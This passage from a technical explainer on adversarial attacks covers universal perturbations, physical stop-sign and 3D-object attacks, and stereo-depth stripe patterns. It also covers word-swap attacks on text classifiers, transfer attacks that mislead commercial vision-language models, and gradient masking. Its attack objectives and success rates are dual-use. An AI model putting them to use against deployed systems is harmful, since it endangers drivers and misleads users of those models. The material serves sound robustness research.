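| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

The rates were at most 2.4 percentage points higher on the sample images than on new ones, so the perturbations had hardly overfitted to the sample. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than the number of labels, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images. These figures count every changed label, even on images the network had already misclassified. The perturbations also transferred to other networks to some extent. The one computed for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of labels on each of the other five networks.

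GoogLeNet gave most of the perturbed images one of a few "dominant" labels, as expected from the linear picture. With 1,000 labels, a perturbation that pushes every image towards one label fools the network on all images except those that already have that label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, but they didn't measure the regions.

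A network has many universal perturbations, and shuffling the sample images produces new perturbations that are nearly at right angles to each other. This makes it hard to train a network to resist them. After VGG-F was trained for five more passes on images that included ten such perturbations, a newly computed one still fooled it 76.2% of the time, down from 93.7%.

Later attacks use stochastic gradient ascent instead of going through the images one at a time. In the version that Shafahi and several co-authors published in 2018, the attacker maximizes

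$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\left(J(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i),\; \beta\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

This is essentially PGD, except that each step uses the average gradient of a small random batch of images and changes the one $\delta$ that they all share. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so without the cap $\beta$, the attack could keep raising the loss on a few images that already fool the network instead of on the rest.

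A universal perturbation works on many images, but the attacker still has to control the exact pixels. In preliminary experiments, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues found that universal perturbations are not inherently more robust to image transformations than ordinary ones (*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, 2017).

### Do distance and angle defeat the attack?

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial examples, photographed them almost straight on with a phone, and found that many still fooled a classifier. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a car sees a sign from constantly changing positions, and that the attack would fail at most of them.

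They attacked YOLO, an object detector, which has to locate objects as well as label them. They altered 100 pictures of stop signs with each of three attacks, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances. Because the prints are much smaller than real signs, these distances are equivalent to viewing a real sign from a few metres away.

| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
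|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| FGSM | 57% | 29% |
| Basic iterative method | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

The iterative attack more than halved the detection rate at 0.5 metres but had almost no effect at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues say this is because the camera can't resolve the fine pattern from further away. But FGSM examples computed for a separate sign classifier had a coarser pattern and did more harm at 1.5 metres, where YOLO detected 7% of them, compared with 30% of the unaltered signs.

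Lu and colleagues also attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, running the detector live at two frames per second. The detector rarely missed the altered signs. In one drive it labelled the sign a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in all the others. A car that took a majority vote over recent frames would have ignored the two wrong labels.

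These results are good evidence against the three attacks tested, but weaker evidence about physical attacks in general, because none of the three took distance or angle into account. The attack on YOLO was also aimed in large part at outputs unrelated to the stop sign, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. They left open whether anyone could construct an example that works under most viewing conditions.

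### Expectation over transformation

Athalye and colleagues constructed such examples with a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). It optimises the input for the best average result over random changes in viewing conditions, such as viewpoint and lighting.

The four-pixel toy model shows why the average matters. Suppose the camera is sometimes slightly misaligned, which moves every pixel one place to the left and wraps the first around to the end. The original photograph is uniformly grey, so the shift alone doesn't change it. The attacker has an L∞ budget of 0.3 and wants the label "gibbon".

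| Perturbation | Pixels | Gibbon's lead over panda, normal view | Gibbon's lead over panda, shifted view |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Best for the normal view | 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 | 2.0 | −2.2 |
| Best for the average of both | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The attack computed for one view fails in the other, where it makes the model more confident that it sees a panda. The averaged attack works in both views, but only barely in the normal one, where it would fail with a budget of 0.2. Athalye and colleagues found the same trade-off on real networks, where an attack that must work under a wider range of conditions generally needs a larger perturbation.

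Write $\tau$ for a random transformation, $x'$ for the attacker's version of the input $x$, and $p_t$ for the probability that the model gives the target label $t$. EOT maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\log p_t(\tau(x')) - \lambda\,\|\text{LAB}(\tau(x')) - \text{LAB}(\tau(x))\|_2\right]$$

The second term penalises visible changes, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. LAB represents colours so that the distance between two of them roughly matches how different they look to a person. The penalty applies to the transformed images because those are what the camera captures.

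Nobody can compute this average exactly, since there are infinitely many possible views. But the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from a few random samples. Writing $L$ for the quantity in the square brackets, the estimate from $m$ transformations is

$$\nabla_{x'}\,\mathbb{E}_\tau[L] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x'}\, L(\tau_k(x'))$$

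The attacker draws new transformations at every step, so errors in the individual estimates tend to cancel out over many steps. Backpropagation has to pass through the transformation as well as the network. For a solid object, $x'$ is the texture (the colours on its surface), and $\tau$ produces a picture of the object from some angle. With the angle and lighting fixed, each pixel of the picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant. The picture is therefore $Mx' + b$, and the attacker gets the gradient with respect to the texture by multiplying the gradient with respect to the picture by the transpose of $M$.

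Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on Inception v3 with random target labels. They applied 1,000 random combinations of rotation (up to 22.5 degrees either way), scaling, shifting, brightness and noise to each of 1,000 photographs. On average, 96.4% of the results received the target label. They then simulated ten 3D objects, with 20 targets each, seen from random angles. The average fell to 83.4%, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points, so some objects worked much less often than average.

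For the physical test, the researchers 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso. The printer reproduced colours inaccurately, so they included errors in each colour channel among the random transformations, along with camera noise and a wide range of lighting. They walked around the objects and took 100 photographs of each.

| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
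|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier labelled normally coloured prints correctly every time. When it did not give the altered turtle the target label, it often chose a similar one, such as "revolver" or "holster".

This answers Lu and colleagues' question for a classifier whose gradients the attacker can use. The photographs show objects at close range, and a person chose the viewpoints, so 82% does not estimate how often the attack would work on a turtle in an arbitrary place. EOT gives no guarantee outside the conditions it averages over, and some ranges of conditions are too broad for any attack to work. For example, no perturbation can have an effect after a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value.

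### Patches

A patch is a visible printed pattern that can go anywhere in a scene. The attacker changes only the pixels it covers but may change those completely, and doesn't try to hide it. *Adversarial Patch* (2017), by Brown and colleagues at Google, used EOT to make patches that work in many scenes. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes the objective as an average over images $x$, transformations $\tau$ and locations $l$:

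$$\max_{q}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau,l}\left[\log p_t\left(A(q, x, l, \tau)\right)\right]$$

where $A$ transforms the patch $q$ and pastes it into the image. A patch therefore combines the two kinds of average, over inputs as in a universal perturbation and over viewing conditions as in EOT.

In the best-known demonstration, VGG-16 recognised a banana on a table. When the researchers put a small round patch, printed as a sticker, beside the banana, the network classified the image as a toaster with 99% confidence. The patch works because it provides stronger evidence for the target label than the rest of the scene provides for any other label, and a classifier must choose one label for the whole picture. This example shows that a printed patch can work, but not how often. *DPatch* (2018) extended the idea to object detectors, which can report several objects at once.

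### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked road signs. Their perturbation had to stay on the sign, because an attacker can't alter the trees and buildings behind it. A mask $M$ restricts the changes to chosen areas, and the attack minimizes

$$\lambda\|M\delta\| + N(\delta) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[J(\theta,\; x_i + T_i(M\delta),\; t)\right]$$

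The images $x_i$ include both artificially altered images of the sign and real photographs taken from different distances and angles, because simulated transformations alone may miss some physical effects. $T_i$ makes the perturbation follow the sign's position in each image. $N$ penalises colours that a printer can't produce. For each colour in the perturbation, it multiplies the distances to all the printable colours, so the penalty is zero if the colour is printable.

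To choose where to put the stickers, Eykholt and colleagues first computed a perturbation over the whole sign with an L1 penalty, which concentrates the changes where the classifier is most sensitive. They then ran the attack again, using sticker-shaped masks to limit the changes to those areas.

The researchers built two sign classifiers to attack. One was trained on 17 kinds of American sign from the LISA dataset and was 91% accurate. The other was trained on German signs from the GTSRB dataset, with American stop signs in place of the German ones, and was 95.7% accurate. The fixed-position test used 15 combinations of distance (5 to 40 feet) and angle (up to 60 degrees). For the moving test, the researchers filmed with a smartphone while driving towards the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles per hour, and later ran the classifier on every tenth frame.

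| Design | Classifier | Target label | Fixed positions | Video from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faintly altered poster covering the stop sign | LISA | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling "LOVE" and "HATE" graffiti | LISA | Speed Limit 45 | 66.7% | |
| Black and white stickers resembling abstract art | LISA | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers resembling abstract art | GTSRB | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |
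| Poster with a faded arrow on a right-turn sign | LISA | Stop | 73.3% | |

The graffiti stickers failed to cause an error five times, all at positions within 10 feet of the sign. The classifiers classified the clean stop sign correctly throughout the LISA tests, so the stickers caused the errors that did occur.

The attacks achieved these high rates under favourable conditions. The researchers had full access to both classifiers and cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled it. When they cropped the art-sticker images more randomly, the LISA classifier gave the target label about 70% of the time and the GTSRB classifier about 60%. Each fixed-position rate also comes from only 15 photographs. The tests covered only the classifiers, without a detector that had to find the sign first or a car that acted on the output.

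The dispute over detectors lasted longer. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* appeared as a reply in October 2017. By December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, three of the researchers who had raised the original objection, had made physical objects that fooled two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) calls this surprising, because a detector draws its own box around each object and the box's position varies, which should disrupt a carefully aligned pattern. They needed large perturbations to overcome this variation.

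### What happened when researchers tested commercial cars?

The attacks work much less often on the systems that manufacturers sell. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, published at the security conference NDSS in 2025) tested existing academic attacks on four commercial cars. The researchers drove each car past altered signs at 5 miles per hour and watched what its sign-recognition system reported. Of the 30 combinations tested, 2 (6.67%) worked. The attacks that worked could be very reliable, but they didn't carry over from one system to another.

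One likely reason is that once a commercial system recognises a sign, it keeps that result until the car has passed the sign's location, even if it misreads later frames. An attacker trying to hide a stop sign therefore has to fool the system in every frame in which it might otherwise recognise the sign.

As a rough calculation, suppose an attack hides the sign in 85% of frames and each of ten frames is independent. If the car takes a majority vote, the attack succeeds 99% of the time. If the car remembers any correct reading, the attack has to work in all ten frames, which happens only 20% of the time. Real frames aren't independent, since neighbouring ones look alike, so the true gap may be smaller. Memory helps the attacker when the goal is to make the car see a sign that isn't there, because a single false reading may then be enough. The success rate per frame can therefore overstate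 or understate an attack's effect on the car.

The rate was also low because the attackers lacked access to the cars' own models, so their attacks had to transfer from other models. Someone who extracted the model from a particular car, or built a good surrogate for it, might do better. The test is strong evidence that published attacks don't generally work on cars, but weaker evidence that the cars could resist an attack designed for them.

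Newer attacks try to exploit the way a driving system tracks objects over time. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed camouflage pattern that looks different as the viewing angle changes. The detected position of the camouflaged object drifts smoothly from frame to frame, so the tracking software predicts the object will move into the car's path. In the paper's case study, this caused needless braking. The evaluation covered only a few perception models and driving systems, so the effect may vary on others.

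### Stripes and stereo depth

Many robots and some vehicles judge distance with two cameras mounted side by side. The software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them, which is the disparity $d$. With a distance $B$ between the cameras and a focal length of $F$ pixels, the depth is

$$Z = \frac{FB}{d}$$

A repeated pattern makes the matching ambiguous because its stripes look alike. If the stripes repeat every $s$ pixels, disparities of $d$, $d+s$ and $d-s$ match equally well. For example, with cameras 0.3 metres apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 30 pixels. If its stripes repeat every 10 pixels, the software could just as easily choose a disparity of 40 pixels, which gives a distance of 7.5 metres, or 20 pixels, which gives 15 metres.

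In practice, stripes don't always have this effect. In one example from *DepthVanish* (Xing, 2025), the software estimated that a small patch with a simple repeated pattern was 7.1 metres away, when the true distance was 7 metres. The paper's attack therefore optimises the spacing of the pattern. *DepthVanish* reports that the optimised patches fooled two leading depth-estimation networks, RAFT-Stereo and STTR, and also worked on Intel RealSense depth cameras in real conditions.

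A test with a moving camera needs many measurements because the stripes look wider as the camera approaches. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) tested two patches by driving a small ground vehicle from 10 metres to 2 metres away from them, recording about 144 image pairs per run. The vehicle had no laser sensor to measure the true distance, so the paper judged the errors against a second estimate calculated from the images.

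An attacker with access to the camera can avoid most of this variation by changing the lens instead of the scene. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) scratched one lens of a commercial stereo camera, which then measured a surface 21 metres away as about 2 metres away. A scratch stays in the same place on the lens as the camera moves, though its effect still depends on the light and the scene.

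The latest work on stripes, by a team led by Sara Rampazzi with two Japanese universities, was due to appear at the security conference ACM CCS in November 2026. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that the team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In a driving scenario, the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system then judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger a response such as braking.

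The team ran simulations and tested a real vehicle and sensors at a controlled facility. The university's announcement doesn't include success rates or specify whether the real vehicle was moving, so we know the effect occurs on real equipment but not how reliably. As a defence, the researchers changed the matching step, where the ambiguity arises, so that the algorithm recognises repeated patterns and avoids choosing a wrong match. They also altered the AI models to respond differently to such patterns. Rampazzi points out that the same errors can happen without an attacker, since ordinary fences also have stripes.

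## How are attacks computed against text classifiers and vision-language models?

The attacks so far change pixel values by tiny amounts, which isn't possible with words. A text classifier turns each word or character into an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to those numbers, but a small step along that gradient leads to a point that isn't the embedding of any word.

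Suppose a sentiment classifier reads the review "The acting is good" and calls it positive with 88.1% probability. The embedding of "good" is (2.0, 1.5). With the other words fixed, the lead of the positive logit over the negative one depends on the last word's embedding $e$:

$$s(e) = 2e_1 + 2e_2 - 5 + 6\max(0,\; 1.2 - e_2)$$

At "good", the gradient of the loss is about (−0.24, −0.24), so lowering both numbers raises the loss. Lowering each by 0.1 gives (1.9, 1.4), but the nearest word to that point is still "good", so rounding to a real word undoes the step.

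### Ranking the substitutions

The gradient can still tell the attacker which words to try. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used it to estimate what a complete swap would do. If $e_a$ is the embedding of the current word and $e_b$ that of a replacement, the loss changes by about

$$(e_b - e_a) \cdot \nabla_{e} J$$

This is the same linear approximation that FGSM uses, but the attacker can move only to points on a fixed list. A single gradient computation covers every position in the text, and estimating the effect of each swap then takes only multiplication. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a 20-word review allows about 200,000 single-word swaps, each of which would otherwise need its own run of the model.

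| Replacement for "good" | Embedding | Estimated rise in loss | True rise in loss | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | −0.5, 1.3 | 0.64 | 3.31 | 3.2% |
| decent | 1.4, 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 80.2% |
| solid | 1.1, 1.3 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 45.0% |
| fine | 1.7, 1.4 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 76.9% |
| terrific | 2.4, 1.6 | −0.12 | −0.08 | 95.3% |

The estimate ranks "decent" above "solid", but of the two, only "solid" changes the label. Swapping a word moves the input far enough that the slope at "good" may not hold at the new word. In this example, "decent" lies beyond the point where the ReLU switches on. The attacker therefore uses the estimate to make a shortlist, then runs the model on each candidate.

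When one swap isn't enough, Ebrahimi and colleagues use a beam search, which keeps the best few partly altered texts, recomputes the gradient for each and adds another swap. With a beam of width $b$ and $r$ swaps, this takes about $br$ forward and backward passes. *White-to-Black* (2019) points out that the attack starts from scratch on every text, using nothing from the texts it has already altered.

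Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked a classifier that reads news articles one character at a time and sorts them into world news, sport, business, and science and technology. In an article about Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's answer from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95%. Using a beam width of ten and a limit of 10% of the characters, the attack produced wrong answers with at least 90% confidence on more than nine-tenths of the articles. When the confidence threshold was lowered to 50%, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average.

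A model that processes text character by character is easy to attack because it builds an embedding for any string, including misspellings. In one such classifier, changing "local" to "loral" produced an embedding closest to that of "moral". A model with a fixed word list would treat "loral" as an unknown word.

### Keeping the meaning fixed

Limiting the norm of the change to an image keeps its original label valid, but limiting the number of changed words doesn't do the same for text. Replacing "good" with "bad" changes only one word but reverses a review's meaning, so the classifier's label should change too.

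Misspellings are the easier case. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a character change only if the result wasn't already a word in the vocabulary. They then asked crowd workers to classify 300 altered articles and 300 unaltered ones. The workers' median accuracy was 85.7% on the altered articles and 87.5% on the unaltered ones, so the changes rarely hid the topic.

For whole words, they required the two words to be the same part of speech and their embeddings to have a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also did not replace common function words. In the toy example, the similarity rule excludes "bad" (0.27) and keeps "solid" (0.97). The rule is less reliable with real embeddings, where words with opposite meanings can end up close together because they appear in similar sentences. *OutFlip* (2021) later used the same similarity and part-of-speech rules to generate unfamiliar requests for training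 chatbots.

Very few swaps satisfied these rules. On a sentiment classifier for film reviews, Ebrahimi and colleagues found only 41 successful attacks with one or two swaps, 2% of the reviews the model had classified correctly. The character attack's high success rate is therefore weak evidence of how easily someone could fool a word-based model with fluent text.

### Images make the problem continuous again

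A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and replies in text. In LLaVA, an open model, a CLIP image encoder converts the image into a series of vectors, a projection layer maps them into the space of word embeddings, and a language model reads them alongside the words of the question. The mapped image vectors can fall between the embeddings of vocabulary words, which are the only points available to an attacker who changes the text. The attacker can also backpropagate from the reply through the language model, the projection layer and the encoder to the pixels, so projected gradient descent works as it does on an image classifier.

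Where a classifier has one label, a language model has a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and it predicts each from the ones before it. To force a chosen caption with tokens $c_1, \dots, c_K$ in response to a question $q$, the attacker maximizes

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p\left(c_k \mid c_1, \dots, c_{k-1},\; x+\delta,\; q\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

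This is a targeted attack with the usual cross-entropy loss, summed over the caption's tokens. If a caption has ten tokens, each with a probability of 90%, the whole caption has a probability of only about 35%. But a model that always picks the most likely next token will still output the whole caption, because each token only has to be more likely than the alternatives.

An attacker with access to a vision-language model's gradients may need only a very small change to the image to control the model's output. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) reports that in 2023 Schlarmann and Hein made OpenFlamingo, an open vision-language model, produce captions they chose, using a perturbation budget of 1/255.

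Fox and colleagues ran their own untargeted attack on two open models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision 8B. They used PGD to alter the photographs for 500 questions from VQA v2, a standard collection of questions about photographs. The table also shows the share of each model's correct answers that the attack removed.

| L∞ budget | LLaVA accuracy | Correct answers lost | Llama accuracy | Correct answers lost |
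|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | | 42.8% | |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 8% | 36.2% | 15% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 10% | 33.0% | 23% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 12% | 36.2% | 15% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 23% | 37.4% | 13% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 41% | 31.4% | 25% |

(Llama's accuracy without an attack was 41.6% in the last run.)

These accuracies are best read as upper limits, even though they look reassuring next to the caption-forcing result, because the attack was weak and the scoring was generous. Llama did better at 128/255 than at 8/255, which can't happen with a good attack, because the larger budget includes every change that the smaller one allows. PGD took only 5 to 30 steps. At 255/255 the attacker could have replaced the whole photograph, yet LLaVA still got half the questions right, perhaps partly by guessing from the wording. An answer counted as correct if it contained a reference answer or was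 contained in one, so "no" would match "snow".

Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama was more robust than LLaVA because its accuracy fell by fewer percentage points. But Llama gave far fewer correct answers than LLaVA without an attack, and at budgets up to 16/255 it lost a larger share of its correct answers than LLaVA did. Llama's accuracy without an attack was also well below the 75.2% that Meta reports, probably because of how the researchers set up the model.

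### Matching an embedding instead of a caption

Caption forcing needs the gradient of the whole model, but the other standard objective needs only an image encoder. CLIP gives a picture and its caption embeddings that point in similar directions. An attacker can take a target picture $x_t$ and alter the original until CLIP's encoder $f$ gives both nearly the same embedding:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \cos\left(f(x+\delta),\, f(x_t)\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

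The target can also be a sentence, with its embedding from CLIP's text encoder replacing $f(x_t)$. The attacker never specifies a reply. If another model's encoder also gives the altered picture an embedding like that of a market scene, that model will describe a market or answer questions as if the picture showed one.

*Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026) shows that an attack computed for one task can also work on another. The paper optimised images to fool a classifier, then gave the same images to LLaVA, OpenFlamingo and BLIP-2 models. The chosen target appeared as an object in the scene in 30% of captions for visible-light images and 41% for infrared ones. When the models had to name objects, the rates were 23% and 47%.

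For commercial models, the attacker computes the change on open encoders and relies on transfer. In 2023, Dong and colleagues misled Google's Bard this way on 22% of images and GPT-4V on 45%, as Fox and colleagues recount. Newer attacks do much better. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, tested one called O-Attack in September 2026 on ten commercial models, using three CLIP models as surrogates and a budget of 16/255. Their objective pulls the picture towards both a target image and its captions, and pushes it away from captions of the original. It also:

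- uses several of the encoders' late layers instead of only the last one;
- averages over ten random crops of the picture, much as expectation over transformation averages over viewpoints;
- penalises changes that work on one surrogate or crop but not on the others.

Nie and colleagues asked each commercial model to describe the altered picture and the target picture. A language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success. Across the ten models, O-Attack succeeded on an average of 77.1% of 1,000 images. The rate ranged from 62.3% on Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% on xAI's Grok, with 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On six of the models, the average was 81.4% when pixel changes were limited to 16/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255.

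A model's output can still reflect the original image when the score is above 0.5. When Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a motorboat to match one of sheep in a field, several models described sheep looking out of a Yamaha truck or boat, and some described the picture as looking manipulated. The attack still reduced six models' average accuracy on questions about the original photographs from 60.7% to 16.1%.

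Letting a model reason for longer didn't help reliably. O-Attack's success on GPT-5.5 was 64% with no reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort.

### How much do the judge and the budget matter?

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured both in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026). They covered parts of each picture with grey patches and asked a model to describe what was left. Their attack, VISTA, concentrated the perturbation in the places where a patch changed the description a lot. It computed the perturbation using eight open encoders. The stronger version of VISTA sent the patched pictures to the commercial model under attack, using 121 queries per image. The table gives VISTA's success rate on 100 pairs of images.

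| L∞ budget | Similarity needed | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 16/255 | 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 16/255 | 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 8/255 | 0.3 | 82% | 46% | 5% or less |
| 4/255 | 0.3 | 26% | 11% | 1% |

The headline figures use the 0.3 threshold. Three people judged 300 replies from the version without queries, without seeing the scores, and agreed with the automatic verdict 93.7% of the time, which suggests the threshold is not as lax as it sounds. The attack looks less successful when measured by keywords, because the replies usually conveyed the main subject but not the details. They mentioned at least one of three target keywords for 78% to 91% of images, but all three for only 13% to 22%.

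*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) uses an even weaker criterion for success. It reports success rates of about 67% on both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, but it counts an attack as successful if the caption's CLIP similarity to the image falls below a reference level. The attack only has to make the caption worse, not make the model produce a caption the attacker chose.

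The same attack on the same model can give different results in different studies. M-Attack, an earlier embedding-matching attack, succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 42.8% of images in Nie and colleagues' tests and on 9% in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's. Both studies used a budget of 16/255, and the one with the lower rate had the easier threshold for success. Chance doesn't explain the gap, since the 95% confidence interval around the 9% ends at 16.2%. The surrogates or the image sizes may have differed. Until someone finds the cause, a low success rate in one study is poor evidence that a model resists the attack.

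### Why do some attacks fail to transfer?

Some failures are due to the attack method. In Nie and colleagues' comparison, two methods published in 2025, AnyAttack and COA, succeeded on only 2.1% and 0.6% of images across the same ten commercial models. AnyAttack trains a network to generate perturbations, and COA uses a single CLIP surrogate. The number of surrogates explains only part of these low rates. O-Attack still averaged a 60.0% success rate on six models with one surrogate, and adding a fourth to its usual three raised its average only from 81.4% to 82.2%.

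Optimised inputs can also weaken a model's refusals, and two groups reported in 2024 that images made for this purpose did not transfer between vision-language models. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer a general explanation for such failures. They distinguish changes to a model's input from changes to its internal representation of that input. Suppose a network computes $w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the representation. A second network can compute exactly the same answers from a rotated representation:

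$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{\top} w$$

Any change to $x$ affects both networks equally, but a change $\delta$ added to the representation moves the first network's output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot Q\delta$. If $Q$ swaps two units, the attacker may be changing a unit that doesn't affect the second network's output. For a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the effect on the second network is typically about $1/\sqrt{H}$ of the harm to the first, or 1.6% when $H$ is 4,096, and is as likely to help as to hurt.

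Gupta and colleagues checked this on ten ResNet-18 classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Perturbations of the input pixels worked almost as well on the other classifiers as on the one they were computed for. Perturbations of internal layers mostly worked only on the classifier they were computed for, though they occasionally transferred at the first layer, where the networks have diverged little.

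They then argue that images behave like internal changes in a vision-language model, because each model's projection layer converts pictures for the language model differently. When they compared open models on CIFAR-10 photographs, no two had similar representations after that layer. The argument is too broad as a general rule about images, since the 2026 attacks change only pixels and transfer well.

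The attacks' different objectives may explain why the two findings differ. An attack that forces exact words through one complete model can exploit quirks of that model's projection layer, which other models don't share. Embedding matching uses only the encoder and makes the picture's embedding resemble that of another real picture. Nie and colleagues found that the late layers of CLIP models and of the encoders in two open vision-language models represent photographs in similar ways. Each model's projection layer has learned to translate its own encoder's output, so it can pass on the false picture correctly. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by running both objectives on the same surrogates, with the same budget and the same judge.

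## How can one tell whether a model is robust or the attack was too weak?

Suppose PGD with a budget of 8/255 lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 60%. The altered images prove that the model is vulnerable on the 30% of images where its answer changed. PGD may have missed perturbations that would fool the model on some of the remaining 60%. If a second attack fools it on a tenth of those, accuracy drops to 54%. The true robust accuracy is the share of images the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget, and an attack can only give an upper bound on it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* makes this point about AutoAttack, the field's standard test.

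*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) notes that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does.

### How a model can hide its gradient

A model can defeat every gradient attack without becoming any more robust. In the toy photograph with four pixels, the logits are 2 for panda, 1 for gibbon and 0 for ostrich. Multiply all the model's logits by 100, so that they become 200, 100 and 0. The largest logit stays the largest for every possible photograph, so the model's decisions don't change at all. But the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

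$$\nabla_x J = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

and it depends on the probabilities. Gibbon's probability is now about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ and ostrich's is about 10⁻⁸⁷. Neural networks usually run on 32-bit numbers, which store panda's probability as exactly 1 and ostrich's as exactly 0. Gibbon's is far below the smallest number that the format holds at full precision (about 10⁻³⁸), and many systems round it to 0 too. Every term in the gradient then vanishes, and FGSM and PGD leave the photograph as it was.

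This is called gradient masking. The hand-made attack from the first section still makes the model classify the panda as a gibbon, and an attacker who divides the logits by 100 before the softmax recovers the original gradient.

Defensive distillation did the same thing to real networks by accident. The defender:

1. trains a network whose softmax first divides the logits by a "temperature" $T$, such as 100;
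2. replaces the label of each training image with that network's probabilities, such as 80% "seven" and 20% "one";
3. trains a second network of the same size on these labels, again dividing by $T$;
4. stops dividing once the second network is in use.

To reach high confidence despite the division, the second network has to learn logits about $T$ times larger, and they stay large after step 4. Carlini and Wagner found that with $T = 100$, the absolute values of a network's logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network.

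The defence cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and higher temperatures seemed to give more protection. Carlini and Wagner's attack then succeeded on 100% of images in all three norms. It works on the logits instead of the probabilities, so its gradient doesn't vanish. The older L-BFGS attack also worked again once they gave it the same objective or divided the logits by $T$.

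Not every failure had this cause. One version of JSMA already used the logits, but it gives a change in a very unlikely label's logit as much weight as a change in the most likely label's, and larger logits make that mistake worse. FGSM still failed after the division, and Carlini and Wagner couldn't explain why.

"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" concludes that defensive distillation adds almost no value. That is slightly too harsh, since distillation raised the average L2 change needed to force a random label on CIFAR-10 from 0.33 to 0.60. But 0.60 spread evenly over 3,072 input values is only about 3/255 per value, so a defence that had seemed to stop nearly all attacks still fails against very small changes.

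### Nine defences in 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the team's new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

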